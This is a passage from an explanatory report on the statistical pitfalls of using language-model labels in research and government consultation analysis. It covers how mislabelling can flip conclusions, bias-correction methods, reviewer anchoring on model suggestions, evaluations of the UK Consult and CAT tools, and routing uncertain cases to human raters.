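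Purely random mistakes do the opposite and make real differences look smaller. If 40% of farmers and 20% of householders mention household cost, and the model gets one label in ten wrong at random, its labels will show 42% and 26%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 16.

### LLM hacking

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a scientific conclusion. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model labels showed a significant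 difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or showed one in the opposite direction.

Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models about 50%. Random labels would have done so 53% of the time. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and missed or reversed the difference in 36% of the cases where the human labels showed one.

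Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether the researcher intended it or not. They found it easy to do on purpose with five to seven prompts per task, many of them simple paraphrases. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one for 94.4% of hypotheses. Where there was a real difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, some combination produced a false difference for about 70% of hypotheses.

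These figures partly reflect the number of attempts. Anyone who runs 90 unrelated tests for a difference that does not exist, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, is almost certain to get at least one false alarm. Attempts cost very little with a language model. Asirvatham and colleagues estimate that rating 100,000 sermons on ten attributes costs $43 with their cheapest model and about $700,000 with people. A researcher who dislikes the first result can run another prompt that afternoon, and readers of the published paper will not be able to tell.

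The usual checks gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement between human labellers did not predict fewer wrong conclusions, and passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee reliable ones. Error rates were highest for results close to the significance threshold, approaching 70%.

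The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better, although gains from size were already slowing. Llama's error rate was 36.6% with 8 billion parameters and still 31.6% with 70 billion. The scoring is also harsh, because it counts an error when a difference just reaches significance with one set of labels and just misses it with the other. But even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the size of the difference was off by an average of 41%.

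Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers record their model, prompt and settings before they see any results, and report every combination they try. This makes deliberate hacking harder but doesn't prevent honest errors, which researchers can measure only with human labels.

### Correcting a total

The remedy is to have people label a random sample, measure the model's average error on it, and adjust the model's total by that amount. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method. For a simple total or average, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. Counting each yes as 1 and each no as 0:

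corrected share = (mean model label over all cases) + (mean of human label − model label over the sample)

The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth due to the luck of the draw, is:

standard error = √(s²/n + m²/N)

Here n is the number of cases that people labelled and N is the number that the model labelled. s² is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the differences between human and model labels in the sample, and m² is the variance of the model labels.

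In the smaller consultation, the model marked 30% of 10,000 replies as raising household cost. The analysts label 500 of them, chosen at random:

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Analysts: yes** | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| **Analysts: no** | 40 | 340 | 380 |
| **Total** | 150 | 350 | 500 |

The model wrongly added the label to 40 replies (8%) and missed it on 10 (2%). The average difference is (10 − 40) / 500, or −6 percentage points, so the corrected share is 30% − 6% = 24%.

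For the standard error, the difference is −1 for 40 replies, 1 for 10 and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The variance of the model labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This gives:

√(0.0964/500 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.0146, or about 1.5 points

If the analysts used only their own 500 labels, they would also get 24%, but with a standard error of √(0.24 × 0.76/500), or 1.9 points. They would need about 850 hand labels to reduce the error to 1.5 points.

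The gain comes from using the model labels to check how well the sample represents all the replies. Suppose the analysts had by chance drawn a sample with too many worried people, and had marked 130 of its 500 replies while the model marked 160. Their labels alone would give an estimate of 26%. But the model marked 32% of this sample and only 30% of all replies, which suggests that the analysts' estimate is about two points too high. The corrected estimate is 30% + (130 − 160)/500 = 24%, as before.

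This standard error treats the 10,000 replies as a sample from a larger public. If the ministry only wants to know what share of the replies it received raise the theme, the model's total over those replies has no sampling error. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) uses a formula for this situation that reduces the standard error to 1.35 points.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried their method on scientific data using other kinds of predictive model. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels instead of 449. In a study of gene activity, the reduction was much smaller, from 900 labels to 764.

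### Correcting a comparison

Suppose the analysts take a single correction from all 10,000 replies and use it to compare householders with farmers. The model's figure is five points too high on average, so they subtract five from each group's figure and get 15% for householders and 25% for farmers. The false gap is still ten points. To remove it, they need to measure the error in each group separately. With 250 hand-labelled replies from each, they would expect to find that the model's figure is right on average for householders and ten points too high for farmers, which makes the corrected figures equal. The margin of error on the difference would be about six points, so they could not rule out a small real gap.

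Researchers often want to relate a label to several characteristics at once, and separate corrections for every combination would need too many human labels. Egami and colleagues designed a method for this called design-based supervised learning. They first train a small statistical model on the hand-labelled documents to predict the human label from the language model's label and the document's other characteristics. To avoid flattering the predictions, they predict each document's label with a version trained without it. They then give every document an adjusted label:

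adjusted label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / (probability of being chosen for hand labelling)

The second part applies only to documents that people labelled. Suppose the prediction for a reply is 0.7 and analysts hand-label one reply in 20. If nobody labelled this reply, its adjusted label stays at 0.7. If an analyst labelled it "no", the adjusted label is 0.7 + (0 − 0.7)/0.05 = −13.3. This number isn't meaningful for the reply alone, because the correction also represents 19 other replies that nobody checked. The average adjusted label over many replies matches the average human label, so researchers can use the adjusted labels in an ordinary regression, the standard calculation for relating an outcome to several characteristics.

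Egami and colleagues tested the method on bills in the US Congress. They estimated how a sponsor's party, chamber and ideology related to whether the bill concerned the economy. GPT-3's labels were only 68% accurate on a balanced set of bills, but combining them with human labels reduced the error by 14% compared with human labels alone, and by 31% when GPT-3's prompt included five examples.

### What the correction requires

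The analysts must choose the sample at random. If they label the first 500 replies to arrive, or the ones that look interesting, they measure the model's error only on those replies. They may sample farmers' replies at a higher rate than householders', but they must give every reply some chance of selection, know what that chance is, and weight the results to account for it.

They also have to label the sample without seeing the model's labels. If they saw those labels and accepted half of the 40 wrongly added ones, the correction would shrink to two points and the estimate would be 28%. The standard error would fall to 1.2 points, so the less accurate estimate would look more precise.

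The labels used for the correction, like those used for the final test, should not be used to write or choose the prompt. The ministry could also use the 500 labelled replies it held back for that test, provided they are a random sample. When human labels are too scarce to hold any back, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way to use the same labels to train a model and to correct for its errors.

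The correction assumes the human labels are correct. Wang and Li point out that it cannot remove a mistake that they all share. If every analyst counts complaints about dividends as household cost, the corrected total will include them too.

The correction also does not fix any individual label. The ministry now knows that about 2,400 people raised household cost, but its list of 3,000 replies still includes about 800 that do not belong there and omits about 200 that do. The corrected total is good enough for a sentence in a report to the minister, but the list is no use for deciding who should receive a letter about help with bills.

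### When the gain is small

If the model is poor, the plain correction can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. In the earlier flood risk example, the analyst and the model each marked 50 of 1,000 replies but had only ten in common. If the ministry used those 1,000 replies to correct the model's total for all 50,000, the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the analyst's labels alone.

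Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the model labels a weight, λ:

corrected share = mean human label over the sample + λ × (mean model label over all cases − mean model label over the sample)

With λ at 1 this is the plain correction, and with λ at 0 it ignores the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the model is biased, so analysts can choose the weight that gives the smallest standard error:

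λ = (covariance of human and model labels) / ((1 + n/N) × variance of model labels)

The covariance measures how much the two sets of labels vary together. For household cost, λ is about 0.67. Using the model labels reduces the standard error from 1.46 to 1.29 points, which makes the 500 hand labels as informative as about 1,100. For flood risk, λ is about 0.15, and the model labels add only as much information to the 1,000 hand labels as about 25 more would.

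Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic wrote that their intervals always improve on those from human labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only for large samples. With a small sample, analysts must estimate the weight from the same few labels, and a badly estimated weight adds error. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between human and model labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. That threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.04 with 500. Using the same labels to choose the weight and to calculate the standard error also tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the labels in two avoids this, but raises the correlation needed.

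*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a model is used to grade another that is at least as accurate, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the paper's experiments, the reductions were even smaller. This limit especially affects developers of the most capable models, because they have no better model to use as a grader.

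Baumann and colleagues reached the least favourable conclusion. When they combined human and model labels without a correction, they found false differences in 30 to 38% of cases where there was none. One corrected method brought this down to about the intended 5% with 100 human labels. But corrected methods missed more real differences, by up to 60 percentage points. Much of that was unavoidable, because 100 human labels leave too much uncertainty to detect most differences. Surprisingly, using 1,000 human labels alone led to the fewest wrong conclusions on average, about 20%, whereas Egami and colleagues had found that adding model labels helped. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Baumann and colleagues counted significant results instead of measuring the error in the estimate. A team with 1,000 good human labels should at least calculate the answer from those alone and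 check whether adding model labels narrows the confidence interval.

### Getting more from each human label

In 2026, Wang and Li tried to increase the gain by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category instead of a single label. A reply with a 55% probability of mentioning household cost then counts differently from one with a 99% probability. After correction, keeping the probabilities saved 6 to 12% of the human labels for news sentences and 7 to 11% for reports of protests. For hate speech, the saving ranged from nothing to about 6%, depending on the model. Without human labels to correct them, the probabilities beat single labels in only five of nine comparisons.

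*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) presents a test that lets researchers check the evidence after each new batch of labels and stop once it is strong enough, without increasing the risk of a false alarm. The test can benefit from a model's predictions even when they are inaccurate and there are fairly few unlabelled cases, where the ordinary correction gains little. When used to test a total, however, it assumes that the model's error rates stay the same, and they differed between householders and farmers.

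Analysts can also choose more carefully where to collect human labels. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) bases this choice on how much the gap between human and model answers varies, because the remaining uncertainty depends on that variation. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) applies a similar idea to labels on which groups of people differ. The method starts with a random batch of human labels, finds which groups' judgements the model predicts worst, and collects more labels from those groups. It records each person's chance of selection, so it can give a corrected estimate and a valid interval for every group instead of one figure for the majority.

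## What does human review of the model's labels add?

The corrections in the previous section depend on blind human labels. Many organisations instead have people review the model's labels and change any they disagree with. This probably fixes many of the model's mistakes, but anchoring can make the reviewed labels a poor check on the model.

### Suggestions change the labels people choose

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of suggested labels in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers and over 7,000 annotations. In the main part, the workers applied a codebook of 20 labels to 200 quotes from group discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's labels either as a list below the quote, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as highlighted answers on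 the form. At least four people, and nearly always five, labelled each quote under each condition.

The suggestions saved no time. People in the control group spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote, and those with suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds, although they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The people with suggestions felt more confident in their answers than the control group did.

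Their labels also moved much closer to the model's. The researchers counted a label as the group's choice if at least three of five people applied it. By this measure, the control group chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested, while the groups that saw the suggestions chose 81 to 87% of them. The note about AI made little difference.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 twice, first against the control group's labels and then against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list.

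| | F1 against control group | F1 against people who saw suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| **Health education and support** | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| **Trust, rapport and relationships** | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| **Basing decisions on data** | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| **Discussion of post-pandemic future** | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| **Average of all 20 labels** | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the whole increase came from the change in the human labels. The researchers got a similar result with Llama 3.1 70B, whose average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when they scored it against labels from people who had seen its own suggestions.

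The suggestions would also have changed the findings of a study based on these labels. The control group applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 quotes, and the group that saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. A health department could conclude from the second figure that data played a much larger part in residents' vaccination decisions.

The workers paid attention to the task. Each got two check questions, based on quotes and labels on which nearly everyone had agreed in an earlier trial. The failure rate was 11.6%, and it did not change significantly when workers had suggestions. But the check questions were easy cases. On a subjective task, many suggestions seem plausible, and someone can read every quote carefully and still accept all the plausible ones.

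The suggestions may have improved the labels. People who are new to a 20-label codebook will overlook some labels, and a list could remind them. The researchers did not compare either set of labels with an expert's, so the experiment cannot show whether the suggestions helped. They also note that specialists might resist the model's suggestions more than crowdworkers did.

### Two people editing the same draft

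The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a much larger test of Consult, DSIT's tool for analysing consultations. The Incubator is the DSIT team that built the tool. In the test, 125 civil servants reviewed Consult's labels for 87,738 responses to questions in a UK consultation on disability and health benefits. In the first phase, two people separately reviewed the labels for each of 17,000 responses. In the second, one person reviewed the labels for each of the remaining 70,738.

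| | Two reviewers compared (first phase) | Consult compared with one reviewer (second phase) |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical labels** | 65% | 73% |
| **Average F1** | 0.710 | 0.816 |

The Incubator concludes that Consult's labels matched the reviewers' labels more closely than the reviewers' labels matched each other, and that Consult is at least as good as a human process. This comparison is weak because every reviewer started from Consult's labels. Two reviewers who edit the same labels can each stay closer to the originals than to each other's versions, even when both improve them.

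Suppose a reply to the ministry raises themes A, B, C and D, and the tool finds only A and B. One analyst adds C and the other adds D.

| Comparison | F1 |
|---|---|
| **Tool with either analyst** | 0.80 |
| **The two analysts with each other** | 0.67 |
| **Tool with the correct labels** | 0.67 |
| **Either analyst with the correct labels** | 0.86 |

On the Incubator's measure, the tool scores 0.80 and the analysts score 0.67, although both analysts are more accurate than the tool. The share of identical labels has the same problem. If two reviewers each leave 80% of responses unchanged, and choose independently which ones to change, they will both leave a given response unchanged only 64% of the time.

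The two figures also come from different phases, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between those phases. Clearer themes would probably also have made reviewers in the second phase agree more with each other, but nobody measured this because each response had only one reviewer.

A smaller set of results shows that comparing scores between phases can be very misleading. The Incubator ran the same two phases on replies sent through a campaign website. In the first phase, Consult's F1 with the two sets of reviewers was about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers. In the second phase, Consult's F1 was 0.86. Comparing 0.86 with 0.48 would make Consult look far better than people, although it did no better than them when both were tested on the same responses. The low scores in the first phase also show that reviewers can disagree substantially with Consult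 when they see its labels.

The median review took 19 seconds, which is not necessarily careless. Responses reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, and people spent longer on long responses and made more changes to their labels. But a reviewer also has to compare the response with a list of themes, and verifying the themes that Consult has selected is quicker than considering all the others.

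Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so they did look beyond the boxes Consult had ticked. Consult may miss themes more often than it wrongly adds them, or reviewers may find it easier to add a theme than to reject one Consult has already chosen. Finding out which explanation is right would require labels from people who had not seen Consult's.

Consult's results are hard to compare over time for the same reason. Reviewers left the model's labels unchanged for 60% of responses in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, and for 64 to 69% in the review of the water sector, according to *Insights*, the Incubator's list of its publications. The rise to 73% could mean that the tool has improved, the latest consultation was easier, or reviewers have become more trusting.

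In DSIT's earlier test, Consult gave exactly the same themes as the senior adviser 62% of the time, compared with 70 to 73% for the two other advisers. This is a fairer comparison because Consult and the advisers had to meet the same standard. But the test was much smaller, with only 600 responses, and Consult used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

### Blind and non-blind tests

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports both blind and non-blind tests. The Department built the tool with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It works much like Consult. In the non-blind test, researchers saw the tool's labels and changed any they disagreed with.

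| | Blind | Non-blind |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | 11 | 7 |
| **Responses** | 9,098 | 720 |
| **F1** | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| **Precision** | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| **Recall** | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| **Kappa** | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Anchoring probably explains part of this gap, and the Department acknowledges the risk. But the two tests used different questions, responses and people, so the gap doesn't measure anchoring alone. The tool's F1 averaged 0.72 on the eight blind questions that crowdworkers labelled and 0.82 on the three that the Department's own researchers labelled. To isolate anchoring, the Department would need both blind and non-blind labels for the same responses, as in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

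Most of the difference between the blind and non-blind results is in precision. In the blind test, about 29% of the themes that the tool gave to an average response were missing from the human labels. In the non-blind test, reviewers rejected only about 4%. A wrongly added theme can be easy to accept, because an analyst who sees "cost to households" beside a reply may find a remark about money and approve the label. But the blind figure probably overstates the tool's errors. For the crowdworkers' questions, a theme counted only if at least two of three people had chosen it, so the tool was marked wrong for any theme that only one person had noticed.

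The Department also measured how much people agreed with each other on some questions. Their agreement depended on who they were and whether they had seen the tool's labels.

| | Kappa between people | Kappa between tool and people |
|---|---|---|
| **Eight questions, crowdworkers, blind** | 0.34 to 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.56 |
| **One question on transport strategy, researchers, blind** | 0.77 | 0.60 |
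| **One survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine, non-blind** | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The tool agreed with crowdworkers slightly better than they agreed with each other, and did so on all eight questions. On the transport strategy question, it did worse than a trained researcher. In the Ukrainian survey, it did better than people, but the reviewers there had started from its labels. The last two rows are based on only 50 responses each, so they are weak evidence about how the tool compares with experts.

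People can also anchor on each other's labels. For the transport strategy question, two researchers labelled the 50 responses separately, and their kappa was 0.77. For two other questions, each researcher labelled one alone and then checked a tenth of the other's work, and the agreement score was 0.99. Those two questions may have been easier, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

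Statistical agencies had this problem long before language models, because they employ people to turn written answers, such as descriptions of jobs, into codes that can be counted. This work took more than 300 person-years in the 1970 Swedish census, according to *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986). Lyberg's two basic ways to check the codes are dependent verification, where the checker sees the first person's code, and independent verification, where the checker doesn't. Reviewing a model's labels is dependent verification with a model as the first coder.

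### The case for the tools

Both tools save a lot of work. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50 to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, and could save £1.5 million to £4 million a year. The UK government reports that in the water review, Consult sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At 19 seconds each, they could review about 4,200 responses in that time.

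The Department's estimate may be too high because it assumes that people would otherwise analyse every response rigorously. Departments sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a large consultation. In those cases, the tool would save less money, but it would process responses that nobody would otherwise have analysed.

People also make mistakes that software avoids. In 29 of 1,200 cases in DSIT's small test, the two advisers skipped all or part of a response, put a label in the wrong place or misapplied the method.

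The ranking of themes changed little after review. In the benefits consultation, themes moved by an average of half a place when the Incubator replaced Consult's labels with the reviewers' labels. Only four of the 140 themes that appeared in at least 5% of responses to a question moved by more than two places. Anchoring would make the rankings look more stable than they are, but the Department's blind test gave fairly similar results. The correlation between the tool's ranking and people's ranking averaged 0.86, and was lowest, at 0.51, on a question where many themes were almost equally common.

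Neither team found that its tool was less accurate for particular groups. Consult's F1 was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not. The Department compared groups by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and first language, and found only small differences. The Department's evidence is stronger in one respect, because it used blind labels, while Consult's reviewers corrected only the mistakes they noticed. But the Department's respondents were paid online participants, who may write more fluently than many people who answer a consultation.

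The Department concludes that people should spend their time reviewing the themes and interpreting the results, and that checking the labels should be optional. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so the exact percentage who raise a theme is weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks. The Department's guidance therefore recommends phrases such as "a dominant view" over precise figures. A missing theme does more harm than a few wrong labels, because the tool cannot assign that theme to any response.

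The evidence supports prioritising the themes in human review. In the blind test, the tool found only 124 (75%) of the 165 themes that people had found. In live consultations, its first list contained 90% of the themes that officials finally approved, but the officials had seen that list before they decided. Officials also read a random sample of responses. In the Department's example, reading 120 of 5,000 responses gives about a 95% chance of seeing all 15 main themes, if each appears in at least 5% of responses.

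Less common themes are easier to miss. If 2% of replies mention home dialysis, there is a 9% chance that none of the 120 will. The tool partly makes up for this by listing rare points separately, and officials review those too. Scottish officials found checking themes mentally demanding, according to *Insights*, and the Department's staff took between 45 minutes and five hours for every 100 responses they read.

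The argument for making label checks optional is weaker. In the blind test, F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across questions, so officials cannot assume that the average applies to their own consultation. The Department's confidence interval for the share of responses that raise each theme does not account for the tool's labelling errors. Officials who only need to know the main concerns may accept this, but those who want to report, for example, that farmers are more worried than householders should check the labels.

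Some human reading is necessary in any case. *Insights* reports that when DSIT used Consult's software on about 800 responses to a call for evidence on digital inclusion, staff still had to read all of them to write the full report.

### Blind samples and planted errors

A sound check starts with a random sample that reviewers label without seeing the model's labels. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) explains that such independent verification misses fewer errors than dependent verification, where reviewers see the original label, but it costs more, is harder to organise and still produces errors. In earlier work on the Swedish censuses, Lyberg found that experts whose codes served as the "true" ones often gave a different code when they coded the same case again.

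At least two people should therefore label each response in the sample separately, which also gives the evaluator a fair measure of human agreement to compare with the model's score. If two of the ministry's analysts each labelled all 500 replies at 54 seconds per reply, the pace of Schroeder and colleagues' control group, each would need seven and a half hours. The ministry could also use these labels to correct its totals.

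A blind sample shows how accurate the model is, but not how many of its mistakes reviewers would catch. To measure that, the ministry can plant errors among the labels it gives reviewers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, did this with 2,784 crowdworkers, who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten figures, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some wrong, copying the kinds of mistakes language models had made on the same task.

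People caught 82% of the errors in which the figure was misspelt or invented, and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that couldn't be recognised without applying the written rules. All the participants saw suggestions, so the experiment does not show how many errors people would have made without them. The 31% rate may have more to do with difficult rules than with anchoring. Either way, it is a warning for the ministry, because applying a codebook mostly means applying written rules.

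Planted errors also help to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose the analysts correct 120 of the model's own mistakes. If they also caught 82% of the planted errors, the model probably made about 146 mistakes, so about 26 remain. If they caught only 31%, it probably made about 387, and about 267 remain. The estimate is accurate only if analysts catch planted and real errors at similar rates. The ministry should therefore base the planted errors on mistakes from its blind sample and include missing themes as well as wrong ones. It should remove all the planted errors after the review.

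The test should include correct labels too, because reviewers can make good labels worse. In Beck and colleagues' study, only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure for BlackBerry that depended on a technical distinction between two ways of measuring emissions.

Beck and colleagues also tested ways to make reviewers more careful. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and this extra work made them reject fewer. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same, at 68% compared with 66% for the other half. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group find errors and another correct them, so that reviewers don't avoid flagging errors to save work.

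The quality of the review also depends on who does it. Participants with more negative attitudes to AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favourably, may miss errors when they evaluate their own systems. A ministry that wants a demanding review should include some analysts who doubt that the tool works.

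## Which cases should go to a person, and what should that person see?

People who review every label spend most of their time on labels that were already right, and seeing the model's answer can lead them to repeat its mistakes. The ministry could instead send its analysts only the replies they are likely to label more accurately than the model, and show them material that helps them judge without suggesting an answer.

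Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee a better result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples) but worse than whichever was better alone (g = −0.23).

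The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people beat the AI, the pair usually beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI beat people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks that one group of researchers ran in the same way show the contrast:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Identifying birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

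In nearly all the experiments, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. Someone who knows birds will notice an absurd suggestion, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one is guessing when they overrule the AI.

Most of those systems predate today's language models. The same team's update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers and finds the same pattern. Pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled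 different parts of the job. That is only a correlation, but it suggests dividing the work between them.

### Routing by confidence

Routing divides the work between people and a model case by case. Jain and colleagues tried it on fact-checking, using 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference labels. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate.

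Deciding which cases go to a person requires a measure of the model's confidence, but Ibrahim and colleagues warn that language models cannot reliably report their own uncertainty. Jain and colleagues therefore ran the model 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs in the wrong format, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict as the model's answer and the share of runs that gave it as the model's confidence. They sent a sentence to people if the confidence was 0.62 or lower. With 33 runs, this meant that a sentence went to people if 20 or fewer runs gave the most common verdict.

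This sent 280 sentences (15%) to people recruited online. Several people rated each sentence, and the majority verdict counted. In a later wave, raters also saw quotations and search results that the model had found. The table's counts of correct verdicts come from rounded percentages, so they may be off by a case or two.

| | 1,638 confident cases | 280 uncertain cases | All 1,918 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
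| **Model alone** | 1,513 | 169 (60.5%) | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| **Routing, people without help** | 1,513 | 200 (71.3%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |
| **Routing, people with evidence** | 1,513 | 237 (84.5%) | 1,750 (91.3%) |

People were less accurate than the model over the whole set, but they added about 30 correct verdicts because they replaced the model only on cases where it did badly.

If the ministry also sent 15% of its 50,000 replies to the analysts, they would have 7,500 to label. At 54 seconds each, that is about 11 hours per analyst. But Jain and colleagues' result relies on majority votes. In the next wave, single raters without help were right on 67.3% of the uncertain sentences. At that accuracy, they would have added about 19 correct verdicts instead of 30. Collecting three votes on each reply would take each analyst about 34 hours.

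### Verdicts, reasoning and evidence

To find out what raters should see, Jain and colleagues divided a new wave of raters into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the model's output. The figures below are for single raters on the 280 uncertain sentences, and the 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| | All | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
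| **No help** | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| **Verdict, reasoning and evidence** | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| **Quotations and search results only** | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Raters who saw the verdict and reasoning gained about 15 points where the model was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. The model was wrong on two in five of these sentences, so the losses cancelled most of the gains. Quotations and search results helped less where the model was right, but did no measurable harm where it was wrong. A quotation the model has misread can still be useful, because the rater can read it correctly.

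Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone did not cause significant over-reliance, but the result was close enough to significance that it would be unwise to call bare verdicts safe.

The ministry could come closest to showing only evidence by highlighting the sentences in a reply that mention money and putting the codebook entries for "cost to households" and "customer service" beside them, without the model's label. None of these studies tested this. The choice of sentences could steer the analyst, so the full reply should stay on the screen.

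Evidence may lose its advantage when it comes with a model's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then showed them a model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported the model, and in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did.

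The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive sources at random, so questions where a source seems to support the wrong answer may be harder. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that being able to check a citation protects readers from a wrong answer.

Showing people the model's reasoning does not seem to protect them from its errors either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, it did not reduce the harm to physicians' judgement from the model's biased answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A short quotation can meet that condition, but a page of reasoning often doesn't because the reader has to check each step.

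The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about explanations. The 2024 one found no significant effect, while the 2026 one linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone. An explanation that merely makes people accept more advice will raise their scores if the advice is usually right, but the advice is wrong much more often on cases routed to people because the model is unsure.

### How much of the gain holds up?

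Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave one of the highest scores on the same 1,918 sentences they used to report their results. Some of the gain may therefore be luck, but probably not all of it, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the model alone. In a later wave, new ratings of the same sentences, made without help, brought the total to 90.3% at the same threshold.

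The benefit of evidence is less certain than the over-reliance on verdicts with reasoning, which had p-values below 0.001. The advantage of evidence over no help had a p-value of 0.023, so luck alone would produce a result this strong about 2% of the time. But the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same baseline, and the chance that at least one would look this good by luck could be as high as one in five.

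The 91.3% also comes from a wave that was open to everyone who had taken part before and had no comparison group working without help, so practice could explain much of the improvement. Single raters with evidence were right on 75.1% of the uncertain sentences in that wave, and raters without any help were right on 74.1% in the next.

In that last wave, evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence reduced single raters' accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. After majority voting, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with everything shown. Routing therefore added roughly two points in this study, and it is unclear whether evidence helps experienced raters.

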